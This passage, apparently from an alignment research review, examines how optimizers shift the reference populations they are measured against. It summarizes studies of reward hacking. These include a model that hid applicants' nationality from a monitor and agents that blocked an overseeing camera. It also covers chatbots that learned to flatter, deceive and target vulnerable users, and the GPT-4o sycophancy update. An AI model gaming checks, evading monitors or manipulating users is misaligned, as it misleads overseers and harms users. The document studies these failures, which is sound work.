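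If the heavy tail comes from the evaluator's errors rather than from wellbeing itself, almost none of this gain is real. Nearly everyone lives as before, and a few lives with absurdly high scores account for the gain. "Catastrophic" here means that people end up no better off on average than without the optimizer, a milder outcome than the one in premise 4. The theorem also doesn't depend on a series of steps, so it weakens the case for fixed anchors as much as for moving ones.

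This particular failure is easy to prevent, because a bounded score, such as a rating of lives from 0 to 10, has no heavy tail. The theorem also shows only that such distributions exist. Kwa and colleagues think an optimizer with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely end up at a different distribution.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts. The results mostly suggested light tails, though one case was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. If a model produced the highest-scoring of these texts 1 percent of the time, its KL divergence from the reference model would exceed 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

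Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety, however. Kwa and colleagues proved that true value can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. They suspect that Gao and colleagues saw true value decline because the errors in that study were not independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where the error tends to be largest in the worst cases, and true value falls toward its minimum as the score rises. In that example, a lighter tail makes the fall faster, which is the opposite of what El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found for independent errors in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

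### Blocked paths and early warnings

The first of two good reasons to doubt premise 4 is that the path to the exploit may be blocked. If nobody lives the exploit and the lives closest to it score badly, a cap on individual change and a requirement that the score never falls could together keep people from reaching it. But the score test usually checks only the average. If 1 percent of people cross a stretch that scores three points lower, the average falls by 0.03, and a gain of 0.04 for everyone else more than offsets the loss. To prevent this, the designers would have to apply the test to individuals or small groups.

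A weak optimizer might also never find the path to the evaluator's failures. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, simple or random behavior is safe and catastrophe requires great competence. They also argue that limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results. A moving anchor makes capability harder to limit correctly, because many rounds of weak selection add up to strong selection.

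The other reason is that people may notice in time. In the one-in-a-million example, the exploit stays below 3 percent for 20 rounds, then goes from 2 to 90 percent in the next 12. With one round a year, a yearly survey of 10,000 people would find about 18 people living it in year 15 and about 220 in year 20. That is a lot of warning, but any popular new technology would produce the same curve, so the warning is useful only if someone checks how those people are doing.

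Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Deng and colleagues predicted when cheating would become dominant in new training runs with a typical error of 11 percent. But they had complete records of smaller runs in which cheating had already taken over, and a way to label each instance of it. Comparable records of human lives would have to come from a trial community that its designers had allowed to fail.

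### What would have to be measured

Designers can measure some of this before optimization begins. An exploit scores well by definition, so any that people already live should rank near the top of the evaluator's scores. Designers could score as many existing lives as possible and send independent interviewers to the top thousand. A random survey would instead need about three million people to have a 95 percent chance of including a one-in-a-million life.

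The interviewers would learn more by comparing the top group's average wellbeing with everyone else's than by checking whether the score ranks people correctly within the group. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that the correlation between score and goal can vanish among the highest scorers even while their average wellbeing keeps rising.

To estimate roughly how many rounds each bad life they found would take to become common, the designers would need its share of the population and its score advantage. They could then use the evaluator to score hypothetical lives between that one and ordinary life, to see whether the scores rise all the way or dip in the middle. This takes little effort, and they could do the same for ways of living that nobody has tried. But they can't learn the true wellbeing of those untried lives from the evaluator, and there is nobody to interview about them.

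## Drift, hill climbing and planned steering

Even if small steps could lead to an exploit, something has to cause those steps, and there are three possible causes. *Undirected drift* is change that doesn't serve the optimizer's objective. In *hill climbing*, the optimizer takes whichever permitted step raises the score most now and ignores later effects. In *planned steering*, the optimizer moves the anchor because the anchor's position affects later scores.

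### What each cause can reach

Undirected drift can reach an exploit without an optimizer, but it usually takes much longer than hill climbing. In the worked example, the hill climber moved the mean by 0.2 a round and reached 10 after 50 rounds. If steps of the same size went up or down at random, the mean would typically be about 1.4 from its start after 50 rounds and 10 from it after 2,500. It would also be as likely to move away from the exploit as toward it. However, drift can have a direction even when the optimizer isn't steering it. If companies earn more from people who live with AI companions, for example, advertising could push more people to live with them.

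In hill climbing, the optimizer only has to compare the next permitted steps by score. It doesn't need a forecast or any information that an anchor exists. All the tilting calculations so far describe hill climbing.

Planned steering needs an optimizer that takes into account scores beyond the next update, predicts how the anchor will respond, and has enough influence to move it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this kind of influence *performative power*. Firms with a lot of it can steer populations toward outcomes that are more profitable for them.

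A planner can pass through low-scoring states that would stop a hill climber. Suppose that light sedation scores three points below ordinary life and heavy sedation one point above it, and that a cap on individual change forces everyone to spend a year on the light dose first. A hill climber never starts, because the first step lowers the score. An optimizer that adds up scores over five years does start, because it loses three points in the first year and gains one in each of the next four, for a net gain of one point.

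| Cause | Connected exploit | Isolated exploit, KL limit | Isolated exploit, cap on each life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undirected drift | By chance | By chance | By chance |
| Hill climbing | Yes | If someone already lives it | No |
| Planned steering | Yes | If someone already lives it | If later gains outweigh the dip |

Planning also changes the speed of the drift. Suppose the optimizer in the worked example, with its KL penalty and $\beta = 5$, can only shift everyone by the same amount. If it maximizes the total penalized score over $H$ rounds, its best shift in round $t$ is $(H-t+1)/\beta$. With ten rounds, its shifts start at 2 units, ten times the hill climber's, and shrink to 0.2. It ends at a mean of 11 and an average wellbeing of −1.2, while the hill climber ends at a mean of 2 and an average wellbeing of 1.5.

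The planner moves so fast because a shift in round 1 raises the score in all ten rounds but is penalized only once, since the anchor then moves to match it. With a fixed anchor, both the gain and the penalty would recur every round, and the best mean would be 0.2 however far ahead the optimizer planned. Planning ahead therefore helps only because the anchor moves. A hard step limit works better here than a penalty, because a limit of 0.02 nats holds both optimizers to 0.2 a round.

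### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can also move people as a by-product. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a mathematical treatment. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on a data point $z$. They then distinguish two kinds of model:

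$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A *performatively stable* model, $\theta_{PS}$, is the best one for the population it has produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model, $\theta_{PO}$, has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the population it produces.

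One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 percent, plus a fifth of the prediction's excess over 50 percent. A model that predicts 70 percent makes the true chance 74 percent. After retraining, it predicts 74 percent, and the chance becomes 74.8 percent. Repeated retraining settles at 75 percent, where the prediction equals the true chance. The optimal model predicts 83 percent, although the true chance is then 77 percent. It is less accurate about the chance, but it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers its average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

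Retraining moves the coin, but not because the movement helps, so the model is causing undirected drift. The optimal model's extra push is planned steering. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) analyzes this tradeoff, in which the model gives up accuracy now to make later data less uncertain. A well-calibrated prediction rule may still not be useful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples of perfectly calibrated rules whose predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes.

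Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining converges. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex with constant $\gamma$, which means that it curves upward at some minimum rate.
- The slope of the loss changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters or the data do. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.)
- The population moves by a transport distance of at most $\varepsilon$ for each unit of change in the parameters.

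If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the coin example this factor is 0.2, so the gap to 75 percent shrinks from 5 points to 1 to 0.2. If any one of the conditions doesn't hold, retraining can fail to converge. For example, it can alternate between two predictions forever if people do the opposite of whatever the model predicts.

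The same reasoning explains when a moving anchor stops moving. In the worked example, moving the anchor by one unit moves the next population by one unit, so the factor is exactly 1 and the drift continues. In the model of social influence, an attachment of 0.05 to people's starting point lowered the factor to 0.95, and the population stopped after moving about one unit.

The comparison has limits. The basic framework has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first, as noted in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026). A moving anchor is closer to the variants with memory, since each step starts from where the last one left people. Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the population responds weakly enough and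 the loss is well behaved, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss. In all this work, the loss measures prediction errors, and an evaluator's errors about wellbeing would be additional.

### When a learner acts on the incentive

An optimizer may benefit from moving the anchor and still never learn to do it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when optimizers do learn this kind of behavior in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behavior causes. An incentive for such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the algorithm's performance. It is *hidden* if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and experience, and *revealed* if it would.

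Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests. In one, a predictor guesses two random numbers, both with mean zero. The best guess is always zero, but guessing more than 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. In the other, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never cooperate.

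Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often gave up present performance for later gains, although the rule that trained each one was still based only on immediate performance. The selection between learners worked over a longer period and favored those that had happened to make that trade.

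A second route, which didn't involve selection, appeared in three of five runs with Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates the value of each action from experience. In those runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It rarely changed its behavior, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. It therefore credited its current move with rewards that its previous move had produced.

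Both routes matter for a moving anchor. Suppose twenty regions each run their own hill-climbing optimizer, and every ten years the designers replace the four with the lowest scores with copies of the four with the highest. A version that happened to have a bad first year and then reached a high-scoring exploit would be among those copied. The program as a whole could then cross a dip in score that none of its optimizers would cross deliberately.

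Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, in which showing people a topic increases their interest in it and people who dislike what they see use the service less. Interests and the user base shifted even without population-based training, because the researchers had built the simulation that way. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster and sped up both shifts. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only above 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that weak learners didn't find the incentive to cause these shifts.

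The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that invested in one copy would leave the benefit to another. This *context swapping* reduced the unwanted behavior in the two tests to near its original level, with some exceptions for small populations, but it didn't work well in the recommender. The tests show that the incentive can start to influence learners by accident, but both used toy environments and don't provide field evidence about people.

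### Rigging and influencing the anchor

With a moving anchor and a KL penalty, the optimizer in effect learns part of its objective as it goes, because the anchor comes from observing people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the general case.

They treat a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given the full history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

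$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h],$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow, from any point in the history onward. Otherwise it is *riggable*. A stronger property is that the process is *uninfluenceable*: the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can do no more than reveal those facts.

Their running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. The child gets 10 points for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals what both think. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whomever the child asks. It is still influenceable, though, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines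 the career. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

A riggable process can make an agent waste effort or avoid learning. If the child loses a point for asking the mother, whatever the career, the child still asks her and ends with 9 points instead of 1. In a small simulation where both parents would say doctor, a trained agent learned to ask neither and went straight for the money, because while it was uncertain, banking still got half the weight.

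A fixed anchor is uninfluenceable because the designers estimated it before the optimizer could affect it, but a moving anchor is riggable as soon as the optimizer can change how people are expected to live. An optimizer that plans might then fund a campaign that helps nobody, just to loosen the next year's restriction, or delay a survey that would tighten it. Riggability is a property of the learning process and doesn't imply that every optimizer will exploit it. A hill climber, for example, moves the same anchor without accounting for what the new anchor will permit.

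An agent could still manipulate an unriggable anchor. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that learns from a coin toss which color it will play and is then rewarded if that color wins. If the program can arrange before the toss to swap the rewards, each reward still has a 50 percent chance, so the process remains unriggable, but the program is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier. They show that any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if it learns from what would have happened without the agent. They also expect that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for a moving anchor because its purpose is to let people change their minds.

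### Preferences that the system can change

An approval test has a related weakness, because the optimizer may change the people who vote. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model for such cases. The model adds a *cognitive state* $\theta$ to the usual states and actions. This state covers everything that affects how a person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change that state.

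A system *influences* a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths $\theta$ could take, compared with inaction. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. If no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*, and the designers have to decide which state's standards to use.

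In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such cases:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
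| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock preferences in, or leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
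| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, about the next step only | Still rewards some influence, and limits capability |
| Privileged | That of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous | That of every reachable cognitive state, none of which may prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

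Approval by present voters resembles the real-time objective, and approval by the original population resembles the initial one. Each of the eight objectives compared either rewards some undesirable influence or forbids too much, so the comparison gives no reason to expect that an objective between these two would avoid both problems. The examples are simple constructions, so they show that an objective can fail but not how often it would.

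A longer planning horizon has mixed effects. It makes more kinds of influence possible and gives early efforts to influence more time to produce benefits. But it can also lead a system to account for delayed harms. For example, clickbait increases engagement today but reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead selects it, though a longer horizon may change that.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, make a stronger case for foresight. They study a language model trained against a learned reward model, which developers keep retraining on the language model's own answers. Over the whole process, an answer's value is its current reward plus a term for how the answer will change the retrained reward model. Standard training drops this term, so the language model exploits the reward model's errors without planning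 to, and the resulting data can reinforce those errors. Restoring the term prevented this in small simulations and gave better-aligned answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

Foresight helps there because people's feedback can correct the reward model. A model that accounts for this correction gains less from answers that the reward model currently overrates. Updating an anchor provides no such correction, because the update records how people live without any assessment of whether it is good. In the worked example, foresight therefore made matters worse, taking people past the exploit in ten rounds instead of fifty.

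### The exchange over short-term quantilization

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a method called *short-term quantilization* that deliberately repeats small steps. An AI system looks for a strategy over a short interval that leads to a position the user would rate as good but would need luck to reach alone. It then starts again from the new position. In chess, Kosoy expects a system using this method to play much better than the user, but worse than an engine that only tries to win.

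In a forum discussion, a critic objected that repeating quantilization makes the safety bound much worse than it is for a single quantilization over the whole game. The critic imagined a powerful system that judges it best to turn off the stars until the universe is colder. People would find this frightening and forbid frightening actions. But if the system rates each small action by how well it serves that goal, it could still turn off the stars through moves that all look harmless, many of which people would misjudge.

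Kosoy replied that the system optimizes each interval only for the user's evaluation at the end of that interval, so it never prefers a move because of where it leads many intervals later. The critic, who had assumed that the system would rate short-term policies by their long-run value, accepted this and noted that the proposal then depends heavily on the user's evaluations.

Kosoy's answer removes planned steering but doesn't restore the bound, which still weakens with every interval, as in any repeated quantilization. Without a plan, the options the user rates highly at each stage gain probability. This produces a long series of improvements if the user's ratings are sound, but hill climbing toward an exploit if they share an error. When the intervals are parts of a human life, living through the earlier ones may also change how the person rates the later ones.

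### Removing the incentive to plan

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed and tested a training method that targets planning directly. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that may follow. A MONA agent chooses the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximizes

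$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn behavior that pays off in the long run, but only where the overseer can see why it would.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

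In the second, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully, and a monitor did not detect this. MONA agents did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

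The third environment was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary agents learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary training ended with this hack in 91.5 percent of cases and MONA in none. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best version still never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer. These results probably reflect very short training runs, in which the agents learned little.

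MONA's protection depends on approving each step without using its later outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model later made, and the agent learned to pass nationality to the copy. Designers would likewise reward the optimizer for planning ahead again if they approved this year's step by scoring how people were living five years later.

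MONA doesn't prevent hill climbing, because hill climbing doesn't depend on planning. Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step hack as one that requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone, and they state that MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. An optimizer can reach a connected exploit without a multi-step hack, because every step toward it immediately raises the score. In the worked example, the hill climber already optimizes only one round ahead, so MONA changes nothing if the approval comes from the evaluator.

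An overseer who understood wellbeing better than the evaluator could stop the drift. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which is sensible when a large step might hide a disaster. But smaller steps make the harm in each one harder to see, as with the tiny fall in wellbeing in round 26 of the worked example.

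## Evidence that AI systems shift the people they are measured against

Hill climbing and planned steering both require an optimizer that changes how people live. This is the second premise of the argument, and there are now many studies of it, some with real people and some with simulated ones. At a minimum, such a study can show influence, meaning that people end up different because of the system. Steering also requires that the change raise the system's own score, such as the time people spend with it or the ratings they give it. These changes endanger a moving anchor only if they accumulate instead of fading.

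### Social media feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues randomly varied the ranking of X feeds to see how it affected the people reading them. They used a browser extension that reordered each participant's feed as it loaded, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension left their feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another.

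Afterward, participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each shift to roughly three years of rising partisan animosity in the United States. About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

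This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the influence raises the platform's score. The added hostility made no significant difference to how often people visited, how long they stayed, or how much they liked and reposted. The repost rate was 1.07 percent with more hostile posts and 0.52 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger study might detect an effect, though the researchers expect it to be small. The experiment also can't show whether effects build up over time, because the final survey came only a day after it ended. By then, the extra anger and sadness people had reported while scrolling no longer showed up.

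Other feed experiments have had weaker or mixed results. Piccardi and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election that found no evidence that a chronological feed or exposure to like-minded sources affected polarization. One attempt to reduce polarization by changing the feed lowered it, while another raised it. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that such changes are too diffuse because they alter the sources or order of posts regardless of content.

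### Persuasion and how quickly it fades

Chatbots instructed to persuade have larger immediate effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared these chatbots with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, in text conversations about British policy that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Relative to a control group that chatted about something neutral, the debaters raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI systems raised it by 12.9. When the researchers limited an AI system to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver.

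Most of the effect wore off, with 1.9 of the 12.9 points remaining after a median of ten months. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children, but after about four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations.

An effect that fades can still accumulate if the system renews it often enough. If the shift in opinion decays at a constant rate, it loses about 17 percent of what remains each month. At that rate, the shift from one conversation every ten months would level off at about 15 points, hardly more than a single conversation achieves. With one conversation a month, it would level off at about 74 points if every conversation had its full effect. Later conversations would probably have less effect, since people who already agree have less room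 to move. The decay rate is also a guess based on two points in time. Still, an optimizer that people talk to every day could build up a shift even if the effect of each conversation faded quickly.

People may also become harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which participants who saw a short general warning before talking to a persuasive chatbot were persuaded less than those who didn't. If such warnings became common, the same system could have less influence in later rounds than in the first.

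### A month with a chatbot

Persuasion experiments measure opinions, but the anchor concerns how people live. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring that. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

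Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Both changes had a regression coefficient of 0.02, on a scale of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 0 to 5 for socializing. Every group used the chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain either change. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) shows why a comparison group matters. In its week-long experiment, loneliness fell after each daily chatbot session, but it also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. On most days, the chatbot users were still less lonely than the control group.

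In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social. Participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have isolated them, or people who were becoming isolated may have used it more. The randomized comparisons avoid this problem, but their effects were small. Personal topics raised loneliness (a coefficient of 0.03) and lowered emotional dependence (0.06) compared with open-ended ones.

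The chatbot's design affected how much people used it. Those with the more expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those with text. If time spent were the score, choosing that voice over text would have raised the score by about 40 percent. At equal levels of use, people with that voice were slightly less lonely than those with text, so a change that raises a system's score can be harmless or even good for people. Daily use hardly changed over the four weeks, so there was no sign of a growing habit, although the daily reminders to talk for five minutes could have hidden one.

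*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI system makes people want to do it again. In two experiments, whose final analysis included 944 people, participants first said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the chatbot wanted a chatbot next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

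Most of the difference between the two groups came from those who talked to a person. In that group, the share preferring a chatbot fell from about 62 percent to 45.5 percent. Overall preference barely moved among those who talked to the chatbot, since the paper's group sizes imply that about 68 percent of them had preferred one beforehand. An optimizer could exploit this without persuading anyone, because people who always talk to a chatbot never have the conversation with a person that would have changed their minds.

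Shi and colleagues also analyzed the 28-day OpenAI trial. People's preferences shifted toward AI and away from humans over that period, but only when the conversations turned personal. Of the studies of people, this one comes closest to showing that a system can influence people to use it more, with an effect that lasts beyond a single session. However, it measured what people said they would choose, not whether they later used the chatbot more.

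### Words that spread and then receded

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often words that ChatGPT favors, such as "delve", appeared in 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation. It compared each word's frequency with a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than this comparison predicted. It was up about 30 percent in education and business, and slightly down in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts.

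Use of "delve" then fell. In the last six months of data, ending in April 2026, it was 15 percent below the prediction in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once they recognized it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models also used it less. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than before. One possible explanation is that people resist only the influences they notice.

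The same researchers tested whether a conversation with a chatbot is enough to cause such a change. In their experiment, 496 people played 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

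Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, also found that words typical of language models had become more common in a sample of more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences, although the effect on speech was only beginning to emerge. Speakers often prepare their talks in writing, so the podcasts are better evidence that people have absorbed the words.

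ChatGPT isn't rewarded when someone says "delve", so it is influencing how people talk without steering them. Still, the example shows how a system's influence gets into a reference. Yakura and colleagues point out that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training later models, as it had seemed to, because earlier models have changed it. Anyone who estimated an anchor from podcasts in early 2024 would have counted some of ChatGPT's habits as part of how people talk.

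### What users approve of

Connecting influence with a score requires both a measure of what happened to people and their ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has something like this for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The study used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The model flagged conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe problem of some kind. In 0.048 percent of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

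Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Ratings were lower when users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. If user approval is the evaluator, these conversations are small-scale evaluator exploits.

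The ratings show only a correlation, since users chose which conversations to rate, and people who come for reassurance may rate any answer generously. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, a learned score of the kind developers use to train chatbots, would favor harmful answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not change the share of harmful ones much. Optimizing for that score would therefore have neither worsened nor fixed the problem on those prompts.

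The share of rated conversations that were flagged rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the topics where flags were already most common. Users may have gradually come to rely on Claude more. They may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. The researchers didn't follow individual users across conversations, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

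### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first statement, admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

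OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because of the positive results from users. It also reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, and that the harm may have come from combining them. Testing the changes one at a time would have missed a problem of that kind, and an acceptance test that checks single steps can miss such problems for the same reason.

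OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Staff changed its system prompt that night to reduce the damage and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

Users probably noticed the change partly because it was abrupt and they remembered the previous version. A series of small updates might have gone unnoticed. The case shows users' approval changing a deployed system, but it provides little evidence about whether the system changed its users, because OpenAI did not report measuring whether the update altered anyone's beliefs or habits.

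### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated users, because it would be unethical to use real people just to see how badly the chatbot treats them. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained it on ratings of its latest version, until the ratings stopped improving. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use in therapy-like conversations and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

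In one experiment, a model learned to give harmful encouragement even though only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users rewarded it. The model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and gave only them the harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else appropriately. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A limit on KL divergence could miss a similar pattern in a real population, because such a limit allows a rare way of living to spread to a small minority in one step.

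One of the four settings in the experiment comes close to steering. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it in the short term and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead and so raised its score. However, the researchers had designed the users to respond this way, and they describe the setup as unrealistic.

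They also tried removing conversations from the training data when a second model judged them harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by bringing up bad weather at the destination. An acceptance test for changes in people's lives could likewise block one exploit, and the optimizer could then find another that the test doesn't detect.

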